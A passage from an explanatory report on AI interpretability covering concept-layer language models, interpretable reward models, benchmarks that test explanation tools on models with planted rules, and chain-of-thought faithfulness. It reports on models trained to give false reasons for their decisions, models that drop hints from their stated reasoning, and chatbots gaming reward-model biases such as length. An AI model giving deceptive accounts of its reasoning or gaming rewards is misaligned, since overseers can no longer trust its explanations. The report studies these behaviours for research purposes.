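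| Model | Basic version, seven tests | Instruction version, six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The basic Steerling scores about 11% below the average of the six other models, which fits the researchers' description of a gap of roughly 10%. The instruction version scores 26% below the average of the five models it is compared with. All of these comparison models date from 2023 to early 2025, and the strongest models of 2026 are far ahead of them.

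The gap doesn't measure how much the concepts hurt performance, because the models also differ in their data, computing power and design. Some of Steerling's weaknesses had other causes. For example, the model trained by filling in randomly hidden words, but the later part of the first training stage hid too many, which lowered its scores on general knowledge. The training text also contained little mathematics or code.

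It is fairer to compare the same model trained with and without the concept layer. Ismail and colleagues did this at three sizes for each of two model types and found that average benchmark scores were nearly the same throughout training. Madsen and colleagues repeated the comparison across a thousandfold range of computing power and found that the concept layer reduced performance by a small amount that did not grow with scale. Coverage and the match between concept names and boosted tokens improved with more computing power. One reason to expect only a small reduction in large models is that the concept layer makes up 4% of the parameters in Steerling, compared with 89% in a model with 10 million parameters.

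The extrapolation to larger models is less certain. The fitted curves imply that with unlimited computing power, models with the concept layer would have a lower prediction error than those without it, 1.19 compared with 1.86 for models that write from left to right. This is probably an artefact, because the smallest concept models do badly as a result of consisting mostly of concept layer, which makes the improvement with size look steeper than it is. Steerling's error was 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 extrapolated from the smaller models.

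### The argument over explaining afterwards

Madsen and colleagues argue that post-hoc methods look for something that ordinary training never created. They apply their conditions to three of the main ones:

- A *probe* is a small classifier that tries to read a concept from a model's internal activity. It can show that the information is there, but the model may not use it.
- A *gradient* covers only tiny changes to the input, but people usually want to know what would happen if a word were missing.
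- A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites internal activity as a few active features. It learns them from a finished model, and two autoencoders with different random starting points can find different features in the same model.

In the medical study, Basu and colleagues trained a probe on Qwen 2.5, an ordinary language model with 7 billion parameters. The probe separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.98, but Qwen flagged only 45% of the hazards. The probe's "hazard" label may also be misleading, because the probe could partly be detecting who wrote the text. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases, while most of the harmless cases were real patient messages.

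Steerling also uses gradients to show which words in a prompt mattered. Its method, Integrated Gradients, adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual word. The baseline is the symbol that hides words during training. This is better than an arbitrary blank because Steerling has learned to treat the symbol as a missing word. But most of the path consists of blends of the symbol and the word, which the model was not trained on.

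Post-hoc tools have the advantage of working on models people already use. Basu and colleagues cite work that extracted millions of features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and traced steps of the computation in other large models. Steerling's method requires training a new model from scratch, so it can't explain the decisions of an existing chatbot. Steerling also has only 8 billion parameters and scores below several older models of its size. A hospital that needs the most accurate answers may have little use for a weaker model, even with a perfect explanation of its decisions.

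Post-hoc tools sometimes give better control as well. Basu and colleagues found a direction in Qwen's internal activity that separated the hazards Qwen detected from those it missed. Adding a large amount of this direction corrected 19 of 79 misses, leaving 60 still undetected, and lost 4 of 65 detections. This was a far better balance than editing Steerling's concepts achieved, but the models differ too much for the result to settle which approach is better.

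Madsen and colleagues think their results make it feasible to build a readable model as large as today's best systems, but nobody has built one. For now, choosing between the approaches means weighing an exact account of a small model's last step against uncertain accounts of much stronger models.

### How a concept gets its value

The exact account covers only the last step. Nearly all of Steerling's parameters belong to the network that produces h. In the football example, we know how a value of 0.9 affected the score of "net" but not how the network arrived at 0.9. Madsen and colleagues state that their definition doesn't require the whole model to be understandable.

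Ismail and colleagues trace part of this by applying Integrated Gradients to a concept's value instead of a token's score. They might find, for example, that "ball" raised the football value more than "flew" did. This shows which words affected the value, but not how the network combined them.

Steerling can also retrieve passages from its training data that resemble what it has just written. The announcement says these passages "drove the output", but Madsen and colleagues say the retrieval measures similarity, not influence, so a football report may resemble the model's sentence without having affected what the model learned about football.

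Knowing the last step may be enough for some uses. An editor who wants less football in a text can lower that concept's value without knowing where it came from. But a doctor who sees that "drug interaction" contributed heavily to a warning also needs to know why the concept's value was high. The network may have produced it because the two drugs are dangerous together, or because the question reads like one from a pharmacology exam. The contribution to the warning would be the same in either case. The doctor could replace one of the drugs with a harmless one and run the model again. If the value stays high, the network is probably responding to something other than the interaction.

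## Scoring chatbot answers on named qualities

Steerling's concepts help explain how a language model picks its next word, but developers also build language models that grade whole answers. Such a *reward model* takes a question and an answer and returns a score, which is higher for answers that people would probably prefer. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways developers use these scores. They can have a chatbot write several answers and keep the one with the highest score, or they can train the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In training, the chatbot also picks up the reward model's faults. For example, if the reward model favours long answers regardless of quality, the chatbot learns to pad its answers.

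Most reward models learn from pairs of answers in which somebody preferred one. Training fits a score r so that

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

A lead of 1 point means a 73% chance that the higher-scoring answer is preferred, but the score doesn't show why. In one of Huo and colleagues' examples, a reward model gives 1.23 to a short, correct answer about mitochondria and −0.92 to a long, less accurate one. Readers can't tell from these scores whether correctness or brevity made the difference.

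### Nineteen attributes and a mixing network

ArmoRM, introduced in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), was an early attempt to fix this. The researchers froze a single-score reward model with 8 billion parameters and trained a linear layer to estimate 19 ratings from its internal activity. The ratings, drawn from existing datasets, include correctness, verbosity, safety and code readability. A few are near-duplicates, such as the two helpfulness ratings, one learned from human annotators and the other from grades by GPT-4.

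A second network turns the 19 positions into a score. It sees only the question and gives each axis a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The developers thought fixed weights were too rigid, because safety should count heavily when a question invites a dangerous answer and hardly at all for a maths problem. The score is

score = Σ gⱼ(q) × [rⱼ(q, a) − λⱼ × verbosity(q, a)]

where q is the question, a is the answer, gⱼ is the weight of axis j and rⱼ is the rating on it. The subtraction is there because most of the axes rose with verbosity. The developers chose each λⱼ so that the corrected axis no longer correlated with verbosity in a reference dataset. What enters the sum is therefore helpfulness minus some amount of verbosity, and the correction may be wrong for a question that needs a long answer.

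The weights can be odd. In a post about the model, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) use it to score a list of synonyms for "beautiful". The largest coefficient, 0.199, is for "code-complexity", followed by −0.109 for verbosity and 0.079 for following instructions. The code-complexity ratings came from a dataset of coding answers, so the model had no training examples of how to rate a list of synonyms on that axis.

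### Five scores and a plain average

*Multi-Head ProbeRM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) scores answers on five axes and has no mixing network. The axes are accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage and fidelity (keeping to the tone and setting of the request). To define them, the developers had OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol write criteria that would explain people's choices in 70 pairs of answers, then condense these into 25 criteria, five per axis. GPT-6.1 Sol and a DeepSeek model graded 20,000 answers from 1 to 5 on each axis. The developers trained a Qwen3 model as an ordinary single-score reward model, froze it, and fitted five probes that predict the average grades from its internal activity. The final score is the average of the five predictions, so each predicted grade contributes one fifth of its value.

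Suppose two answers to the same question get these invented scores:

| Quality | Answer A | Answer B | Contribution to A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.5 | 3.5 | +0.2 |
| Compliance | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Clarity | 3.0 | 4.5 | −0.3 |
| Coverage | 4.0 | 3.0 | +0.2 |
| Fidelity | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Average | 3.9 | 3.8 | +0.1 |

Answer A won because its greater accuracy and coverage outweighed its poorer clarity. Answer B would have tied with half a point more on any axis. The axes are weighted the same way for every question.

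A network can also set the weights. If it gives accuracy 0.4, compliance and clarity 0.2 each, and the other two 0.1 each, A wins by 4.0 to 3.8. If it swaps the weights of accuracy and clarity, B wins by 4.0 to 3.7. The score is still an exact weighted sum, and anyone can print the weights. But B now wins partly because clarity counted double, and that weight came from an opaque model. Since the weights can change with each question, an auditor who knows how much clarity counted for one question doesn't know how much it will count for the next.

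A plain average can also hide a low score on an important axis. An answer that scores 2 for accuracy and 5 on every other axis averages 4.4 and beats one that scores 4 on every axis, which would be a bad result for a question about drug doses. Equal weights also don't guarantee equal influence. If answers differ a lot in clarity and little in accuracy, differences in clarity will determine most rankings.

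### Damaging one quality at a time

Wang, Wu and colleagues tested whether the scores matched the qualities they were named for. A language model rewrote 200 good answers five times, each time making one quality worse, and human reviewers corrected the rewrites. The table shows the average fall in each score, with the overall score in the last column.

| Damaged quality | Accuracy | Compliance | Clarity | Coverage | Fidelity | Overall |
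|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | **0.15** | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Compliance | 0.33 | **0.63** | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Clarity | 0.63 | 0.86 | **0.93** | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Coverage | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.07 | **0.14** | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Fidelity | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.10 | **0.17** | 0.13 |

Each edit lowered the score for its targeted quality most, so the names aren't arbitrary. But every edit lowered all five scores, and the targeted quality accounts for only a quarter to a third of the overall fall. When editors tried to damage only clarity, the list of contributions puts three quarters of the loss under other qualities.

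Some of that spillover may be legitimate. *AGORA* (2026), a method for combining the verdicts of AI judges, assumes that qualities go together, since an incoherent summary is often less relevant as well. The criteria also overlap, because compliance includes following instructions about format. The rest may be leakage, as in the bird models. The two graders could help separate these explanations by grading the damaged answers too. If their compliance grades stayed level while the compliance score fell by 0.86, the score would be responding to something other than compliance. Another check supports the axis names, because after Wang, Wu and colleagues removed what each axis shares with the other four, each score still correlated with the grades for its own quality at 0.59 to 0.79.

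The paper calls the scores "causally faithful" based on the edits. In this report's terms, the average is causally faithful by construction, and the edits test semantic faithfulness.

The overall column is a little worrying because making an answer less accurate lowered its score by 0.10 points, while making it less clear lowered it by 0.73. The clarity edits may have been more drastic. If they weren't, a chatbot trained on these scores would gain more from clear writing than from accuracy.

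Reward models are known to be biased by an answer's length and style. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) notes that they often score long answers highly whether or not the answers help. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured five high-quality reward models and still found biases involving length, flattery, overconfidence and the styles of particular chatbots. On RM-Bench, a test that varies length and formatting, the larger ProbeRM ranks 73.0% of pairs correctly and ArmoRM 67.6%. This is some evidence about ProbeRM's final ranking, but it doesn't show which of the five scores rise when an answer merely gets longer. An auditor could find out by padding answers with repetition and scoring them again.

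### Accuracy against single scores

Wang, Wu and colleagues compared ProbeRM with other reward models on four benchmarks. One contains 1,000 pairs of answers from educational apps, along with professional teachers' choices between the answers in each pair. Skywork is a single-score model.

| Model | RewardBench 2 | Teachers' choices | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 8 billion parameters | 71.5% | 56.5% | 64.7% |
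| ArmoRM, 8 billion | 65.4% | 53.6% | 60.0% |
| ProbeRM, 4 billion | 68.2% | 61.5% | 66.0% |
| ProbeRM, 8 billion | 69.5% | 64.4% | 68.1% |

Named axes therefore don't prevent a reward model from beating a good single-score one, but they aren't the main reason for ProbeRM's results either. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 62.5% as an ordinary reward model, before the developers added any probes. A single probe trained on the average of the five grades raised this to 67.0%, and five separate probes raised it to 68.1%. For the smaller model, the figures were 61.3%, 65.9% and 66.0%. Most of the gain came from the extra grades and from reading more of the internal activity. This isn't surprising, since five plain linear probes fitted by least squares would average out to exactly the same score as one probe fitted to the average grade. (ProbeRM's probes are slightly different because a curve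 keeps each score between 1 and 5.)

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on the original RewardBench in 2024, compared with 83.6 for the single-score model it was built on. It was also trained on additional ratings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of naming the axes.

Models trained only on separate ratings often do worse than single-score ones. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, blame the shortage of good ratings, which are harder to collect than simple preferences. They trained a single score and several named scores on one shared network, and each improved the other. A chatbot trained against the combined model was also less able to raise its score without writing better answers, as judged by a separate reward model, probably because a trick that raises one rating may not raise the others.

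### Where in the network the score forms

In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) examined Skywork and ArmoRM, which both have 32 layers. Nadaf applied the final scoring weights to the internal activity after each layer and recorded where the gap between the better and the worse answer first reached half its final size. In Skywork this happened about 90% of the way through the network for all four qualities tested. In ArmoRM it happened earlier, between 64% and 78% on average, and varied much more from pair to pair. Nadaf attributes the difference to ArmoRM's multiple axes. But the measurement used the average of ArmoRM's 19 scoring directions, so it left out the weights that the mixing network sets for each question.

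Nadaf also split each score into the contributions of 64 components, two per layer, and compared these with the effects of an intervention. For one pair of answers per quality, Nadaf replaced a component's activity on the better answer with its activity on the worse one and recomputed the score. The components with large contributions were not the ones whose replacement changed the score most. In Skywork's helpfulness example, the last layers contributed most, but replacing activity in the first layer had the largest effect. Later layers can make up for a missing late contribution, but they all depend on the first layer. There were too few pairs for the exact correlations to mean much, but as with steering in Steerling, contributions that add up exactly did not predict the effect of an intervention.

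### Features with names added later

Interpretable reward models don't need a fixed list of qualities. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes SARM, which passes activity from halfway through a language model to a sparse autoencoder with tens of thousands of features. The score is a weighted sum of the few features that are active. GPT-4o then names each feature based on passages that activate it. For example, "Calculations and programming" has a positive weight and "Harmful actions and advice" has a negative one.

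The feature names are explanations added afterwards, as with Steerling's discovered concepts. Some features activate too rarely to be named, and some of the names given look doubtful. For example, the passages behind "Ethical considerations" include a routine offer to answer further questions, so that feature may raise an answer's score for being polite rather than ethical. The largest SARM scores 73.6 on the reward-model benchmark RewardBench 2, ahead of Skywork at 71.8 and ArmoRM at 66.5 in the same comparison.

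### Written reasons that someone can test

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) leaves the reward model unchanged and trains a second language model to explain its scores. Given two answers and which one scored higher, the explainer lists features that might be responsible, such as "breaks the solution into ordered steps". To test each feature, a language model adds it to the losing answer, which should raise that answer's score, and removes it from the winning answer, which should lower that answer's score. The explainer then learns to prefer features that pass both tests.

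On new pairs, fewer than half of its reasons passed both tests (38% to 48%, depending on the models involved), compared with 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's and 19% to 23% of those from an older method with a predefined list of attributes. Clumsy rewriting may have caused some of the failures. A reason can also pass both tests and still be wrong. For example, adding ordered steps usually makes an answer longer, so a reason that cites steps could pass even if the reward model scores answers on length and not on steps. The rewriting instructions are to keep the length the same as far as possible, but that is hard to do.

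The reasons identified the winner much more reliably. The explainer with the best two-way result, 48%, wrote reasons that let a reader predict the reward model's preference 92% of the time.

### Fixed lists and open lists

He, Wu and colleagues argue that a predefined list of qualities may be too coarse and can't reveal a preference that isn't on it. From 50 pairs scored by one reward model, their method found six suspicious preferences, including repeating the user's details, adding unrequested uses, and stating precise uncertainty ranges. ProbeRM has no axis for any of these. If ProbeRM shared the first preference, an answer that repeated the user's details might get a higher score for fidelity. The five contributions would still add up to the whole score, so an auditor would see no gap to investigate.

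He, Wu and colleagues used these findings to retrain that reward model on pairs in which the worse answer had one of the suspicious features. Its accuracy on a test of such tricks rose from 70.2% to 78.7%, compared with 76.2% after training on the same amount of ordinary data. Its score on a general benchmark fell slightly, from 63.5% to 62.2%.

But an open list may be incomplete. In the tests, the explainer wrote three reasons per pair, and the method doesn't measure how much of the score difference those reasons leave unexplained. A seventh preference may not have appeared in those 50 pairs, or the explainer may have missed it. ProbeRM accounts for every point, but only in terms of its five scores, which may themselves contain unnamed preferences.

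An auditor can use an open search to identify a possible preference in a reward model, then use the fixed axes to see which scores it affects. For example, if the search suggests that some reward models favor answers that repeat the question, the auditor could add a sentence repeating the question to a few hundred answers and check which of ProbeRM's five scores change. If fidelity rises each time, the fidelity score is partly rewarding repetition, which its name doesn't suggest.

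## Testing explanation tools on models with a known rule

Nobody can say whether RewardExplainer found every suspicious preference in a reward model, because no list of the model's true preferences exists. Most explanation tools are hard to grade for the same reason. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model to follow a rule they chose and then checking whether a tool can find it.

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tests explanation tools on 720 small language models. Each is a copy of Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, lightly retrained on 100,000 examples of one made-up rule. Each model answers one yes-or-no question: whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a situation violates a policy. Its input has ten named fields, such as a car's price, colour and fuel economy, and its rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of them. The researchers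 kept only models that followed their rule in more than 95% of new cases.

### One rule and a false reason for it

Earlier tests of this kind often used models that described their decision rule when prompted, so an auditor with an elaborate internal tool may have succeeded just by asking. Zhong and colleagues therefore trained a third of their models to give the true reason after their answer, a third to give no reasons, and a third to give reasons from a second tree that shares no fields with the real one.

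In an example from the policy scenario, the real rule uses the level of oversight, whether logging is on, and the estimated risk. An unauthorised user with a trust score of 22 out of 100 makes a request with a complexity of 85 and a risk of 90. Oversight is low and logging is off. The model's output is yes. A truthful model's explanation is that oversight is low, logging is off and the risk is above 70. An untruthful model's explanation is that the user is unauthorised, the complexity is above 80 and the trust score is below 50.

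Every statement in the false explanation is true of the request, so an auditor who compares the explanation with the request will find no mistake. But the model's answer does not depend on authorisation, so it would still be yes if the user were authorised.

### Ten examples and one tool

The auditor in these tests is a pair of language models. GPT-5.1 receives ten randomly chosen cases with the tested model's answers and one tool's output on those cases, then writes a proposed rule for how the tested model decides. GPT-4.1 applies that rule to 90 other cases. *Accuracy* is the share of those 90 cases for which GPT-4.1 correctly predicts the tested model's answer.

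The *field score* measures how well the auditor's rule identifies the right fields. Suppose the true rule uses oversight, logging and risk, and the auditor names oversight and trust. Half of the auditor's fields are correct, and they cover a third of the fields in the true rule. The score is the harmonic mean of these two fractions, which is 40%.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a tool can add:

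gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Here Y is the model's answer to a new case X, W is the tool's output, D is the ten examples and V is the model's own explanation. I is the mutual information between W and Y given X, D and V. The formula compares the best possible auditor with and without the tool.

Suppose the examples and the explanation make "yes" 60% likely. The auditor's best guess is "yes", which is right 60% of the time. The tool's output then moves the probability to either 90% or 30%, equally often. The auditor guesses "yes" in the first case and is right 90% of the time, and guesses "no" in the second and is right 70% of the time. The average is 80%, a gain of 20 points. This is smaller than the average shift in probability, which is 30 points. The gain can never exceed that shift, and Pinsker's inequality limits the shift based on how much information the output adds.

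If the model's own explanation already gives the whole rule, the tool has no information to add, so the gain is zero. Otherwise the limit is loose, since about 0.03 bits of information allows a gain of 10 points. The limit also doesn't apply to an imperfect auditor, who may do better with a tool that only makes the ten examples easier to use.

### Which tools helped

To get a model's own explanation, the researchers start its reply with "yes, because" or "no, because" and let it continue. The other tools look inside the model:

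- The *gradient* tool measures how fast the gap between the scores of "yes" and "no" would change if the numbers representing a word changed slightly, and adds this up over the words in each field. If a model's score were 4 × (logging off) + 0 × (tool access), the gradients would be 4 and 0.
- *RelP*, short for relevance patching, works backwards through the network in a similar way but with modified rules at some steps.
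- The *logit lens* shows which words the model would favour if its computation stopped at each layer.
- The *sparse autoencoder* tool lists the features that most affected the answer, with their names.
- *Circuit tracing* maps how such features influence one another between the input and the answer.

The first three columns of figures show accuracy for each kind of model. The last column shows the field score for models that learned to give no reasons.

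| Added to the ten examples | True reasons | No reasons | False reasons | Field score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 61.6% |
| Model's own explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% | 65.7% |
| RelP | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% | 78.4% |
| Gradient | 75.8% | 77.9% | 77.6% | 73.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% | 63.2% |
| Logit lens | 72.8% | 74.6% | 75.5% | 62.1% |
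| Circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% | 60.2% |

Reading a model's explanation of its own decisions worked at least as well as any internal tool when the explanation was true, but slightly worse than using the ten examples alone when it was false. When the explanation was false or missing, the two gradient-based tools added about 3 to 5 percentage points. The sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and circuit tracing never beat the ten examples alone by more than half a point.

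The gradient-based tools were better at finding the fields than at predicting decisions. On four-field rules, RelP raised the field score from 34% to 57% but accuracy only from 57% to 61%. A four-field tree has 15 branching points, each of which can have its own threshold, and an auditor can know that price matters without knowing the thresholds.

Part of the gain in accuracy may also come from GPT-5.1 making poor use of the examples. Zhong and colleagues wrote a program that generates 200,000 random decision trees, keeps those that fit all ten examples and combines their votes. It uses no internal information, yet it was right 78.5% of the time on the models with false reasons, almost the same as RelP. The program had the advantage of being designed for rules that are trees. RelP was clearly better at finding the fields, with 78% against the program's 68% on the models without reasons.

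The researchers also had an AI agent, Claude Code, try to build a better auditor. It tested 78 versions in about 25 hours, and the best was only 1 to 2 points more accurate than RelP. It discarded more than 45 ideas, including several based on sparse autoencoders, and didn't find a new kind of useful signal.

### What the field is and whether it matters

One of the car models follows the rule "buy if the car is used". For a used BMW from 2016, RelP gives its highest score to the car's condition (7.85), ahead of price (6.82) and year (4.80). One version of the sparse autoencoder tool lists features named "describing condition", "references to the BMW brand and its products" and "features related to automobile safety". These names fit the car well, but the features would probably also be active if the rule depended only on price, so the auditor can't tell from them which field determines the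 decision.

Zhong and colleagues measured this on 80 car models. For each tool, they calculated how much of the variation in its scores comes from which field it is scoring, and how much more comes from whether that field is in the rule. The figures were 3% and 56% for RelP, 5% and 19% for the gradient tool, and 47% and 2% for the logit lens, so the logit lens tends to score some fields higher than others whatever the rule is. The researchers conclude that most tools measure how the model represents the task rather than how it decides.

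This fits the logit lens well but the sparse autoencoder less well. The version of the autoencoder in the results table had almost no bias towards particular fields (0.5%), but its scores also carried almost no information about the rule (0.1%). The researchers suggest that its features don't divide up the gradient properly. They didn't include circuit tracing in this analysis, so the poor results of circuit tracing remain unexplained.

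### How much the test can tell

Zhong and colleagues argue that tools that fail on such simple models are unlikely to work on harder ones. That is reasonable for tools meant to show which inputs decide an answer. But the sparse autoencoders came from the original Gemma, before anyone added the rules, so they may have had no feature for a new rule. Mixing ordinary text into the retraining to keep the models closer to the original didn't help.

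The auditors also couldn't choose their cases. An auditor who could change one field at a time and rerun the model might find the deciding fields without any internal tool. RelP's lead over the examples alone grew to about 10 points when there were only three examples, and it shrank with more examples. The results therefore apply mainly to auditors who have few decisions to look at and can't request more.

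The rules are also unusually simple, because each depends on at most four of ten labelled inputs. A real model may combine weak evidence from hundreds of inputs or use something that has no name, and tests on natural behaviour have to handle both cases. The false explanations were entirely false, and an explanation that named two deciding fields but left out a third might be harder to catch.

Researchers can also plant a rule without retraining a model. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, put rules in the question, such as telling a model to rate a patient as urgent if the notes contain a code word like "velvet". These models give probabilities for a fixed list of answers and write no text. Some rules applied if the notes contained either of two words, and others only if they contained both. When a model was almost certain of its answer,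 calculating SHAP values on log-odds instead of probabilities made the either-word rules easier to detect and the both-words rules harder to detect.

*LLM GerryMandering* (2026) tests methods that look for combinations of personal characteristics with a joint effect on a model's answers. It rebuilds datasets from real answers and plants such effects in some of them. In the others, every effect a method reports is a false alarm. Pando has no such control, but its false explanations serve a similar purpose by showing how often auditors name fields that play no part in the decision. Auditors who read those explanations named decoy fields at a rate of 21.8%, compared with 15.2% expected by chance.

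### Deleting what the explanation cites

For most models nobody knows the rule, so researchers delete the inputs that an explanation cites and check whether the output changes. As with the lender that refuses anyone with late payments or a low income, this test can fail when the remaining inputs are enough to produce the same output. One of Delaunay's patients has "sudden facial droop and slurred speech", and the model gives a 98.7% probability that the case is urgent. Deleting any single word lowers that probability by less than one percentage point. Ranking the words by these drops puts "glasses" third and "arrived" fourth. LIME, which deletes many words at once, puts "droop", "slurred" and "sudden" first.

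The result also depends on what replaces the deleted input. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, studied models that sort silicon wafers by their pattern of faulty chips. Each model comes with a heat map that ranks the pixels by importance. The test removes pixels in that order, in 20 steps, and records the probability the model gives its original answer. The area under this curve is the *deletion score*. A low score means the probability fell early, as it should if the top-ranked pixels mattered.

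Three of the models use *Grad-CAM*, which computes a coarse heat map from gradients at a late layer. The fourth, ViT, uses *attention rollout*, which combines attention weights across all layers.

| Model and heat map | Pixels set to zero | Pixels blurred | Set to zero in random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 | 0.480 |
| Swin, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 | 0.475 |
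| ResNet, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 | 0.498 |
| DenseNet, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 | 0.508 |

Attention rollout is easily the best method when pixels are set to zero, but nearly the worst when they are blurred. On these maps, zero means no chip at that spot, so zeroing removes a fault completely. Blurring fills the gap from neighbouring pixels, which may leave a cluster of faults partly visible. But zeroing can also produce wafers unlike any the model has seen, and the probability may fall for that reason.

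The last column shows that Grad-CAM did no better on ResNet and DenseNet than removing pixels at random. ResNet's heat maps had almost the same blob in the upper left for every wafer, whatever the fault.

To separate the effect of the heat-map method from the model's, Jia and colleagues also applied Grad-CAM to ViT. The deletion score rose to 0.492, about the same as for random removal, so attention rollout was responsible for ViT's good result. A third method, RISE, hides random parts of the image 4,000 times and records how the output changes. It scored between 0.09 and 0.13 on all four models. RISE hides pixels by setting them to zero, as the deletion test does, which may have helped it.

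The ranking reversed on a second set of images, photographs of products such as carpets and transistors. ResNet with Grad-CAM had the best score of the four original pairings (0.413) and ViT with attention rollout had the worst (0.770), even though the test still set pixels to zero. RISE did worse than Grad-CAM on all three models that used it. The models had different training this time, and the researchers ran each only once, so the cause of the reversal is unclear.

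On the photographs, ViT's heat maps also overlapped most with the actual defects, despite having the worst deletion score. An inspector judging by eye would probably have preferred them, but a heat map can mark the defect correctly while the model bases its answer on something else.

### Scrambling the model's weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced another test, which replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers and produces the explanation again. If the explanation stays the same, it can't depend on what the model learned. A second version compares the original model's explanations with those of a new model trained on shuffled labels.

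Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but Guided Backprop failed. Guided Backprop discards negative gradients on the way back through the network. Its images barely changed when the researchers scrambled the weights, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using any model.

Methods that multiply the gradient by the input gave a mixed result. If three pixels have brightness 5, 0 and 5, and the learned weights are 2, 3 and −1, the products are 10, 0 and −5. With random weights of −1, 4 and 2, the products are −5, 0 and 10. The signs have flipped, but the dark pixel still gets zero and the bright ones still stand out. For a white digit on a black background, such a method will show the digit whatever the model has learned, and a viewer may mistake that for a sensible explanation.

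Passing the test shows only that an explanation depends on the weights. Grad-CAM passed in 2018, yet on two of the wafer models it ranked pixels no better than chance. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) shows that uninformative heat maps can easily get high scores. A picture of random dots would pass if it changed completely whenever the weights changed, although it would contain no information about the model's reasons.

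The test can also underrate a good method. Researchers usually scramble the layers nearest the output first, which leaves the earlier layers intact. Parts of the network that were strongly active probably still contribute a lot to the output, so a correct explanation of the partly scrambled model should resemble the explanation of the original model. The 2022 paper concludes that the test is unsuitable for ranking methods.

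## Explaining what language models do in real conversations

Nobody has planted a rule in an ordinary chatbot conversation, so nobody can look up why the chatbot answered as it did. The easiest thing to try is asking it. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) class such self-explanations as post-hoc because the model writes them after answering. They also found that measures of whether a self-explanation is faithful can disagree substantially.

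Many models also write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This text can help produce the answer but still leave out the factor that decided it.

### Planting a hint

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues devised a simple test for such omissions. The researcher asks a model the same question twice, once without a hint at the answer and once with one. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) lists typical hints, including a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C, made-up metadata marking C as correct, and grading code that accepts only C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researcher checks whether the written reasoning mentions the hint's influence.

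*CRoS* (2026) scores the result as

acknowledgement rate = changed answers whose reasoning admits the hint's influence ÷ all answers that the hint changed

The test uses only questions that the model answers correctly without a hint, and every hint suggests a wrong answer. The questions are open-ended, so the model is unlikely to reach the hinted answer by luck. Suppose a model gets 200 questions right, the hints change 50 of its answers, and the reasoning mentions the hint in 10 of those. The rate is 10 out of 50, or 20%. The other 150 answers don't count, since a model has no reason to mention a hint that made no difference.

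The models tested in 2023 almost never acknowledged the hint. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues ran the test on models trained to reason at length, which still often left out hints that had changed their answers. Other researchers have since moved the hint out of the question, for example into a file that the model opens while working. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found that the hint's placement affects how faithful the model's stated reasoning is.

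*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested two Qwen models with written reasoning switched off. One set of questions used Reddit posts asking whether the poster had behaved badly, with the user's own opinion added as the hint. The other used exam questions with hints like the professor's. Each model was then asked why it had answered as it did. When the user's opinion had changed the verdict, the model with 8 billion parameters cited it 1% of the time and the one with 397 billion never did. When an exam hint had changed the answer, the rates were 9% and 38%. The models gave these explanations after answering, so the rates aren't directly comparable with those for a chain of thought.

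Ordinary training can also produce models that use hints without mentioning them. In one experiment in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a model practised arithmetic problems that came with hints. The hints were correct 75% of the time, so a model could score about 75% by copying them. Under standard reinforcement learning, the model followed wrong hints more and more often while rarely mentioning them. Four modified training methods all made the model mention hints substantially more often.

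A hint test covers one cue that the researcher chose and one kind of change in the answer, so good results may not carry over to anything else. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method for more faithful reasoning that gained 35 percentage points on hint tests but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions.

### Solving problems without writing them out

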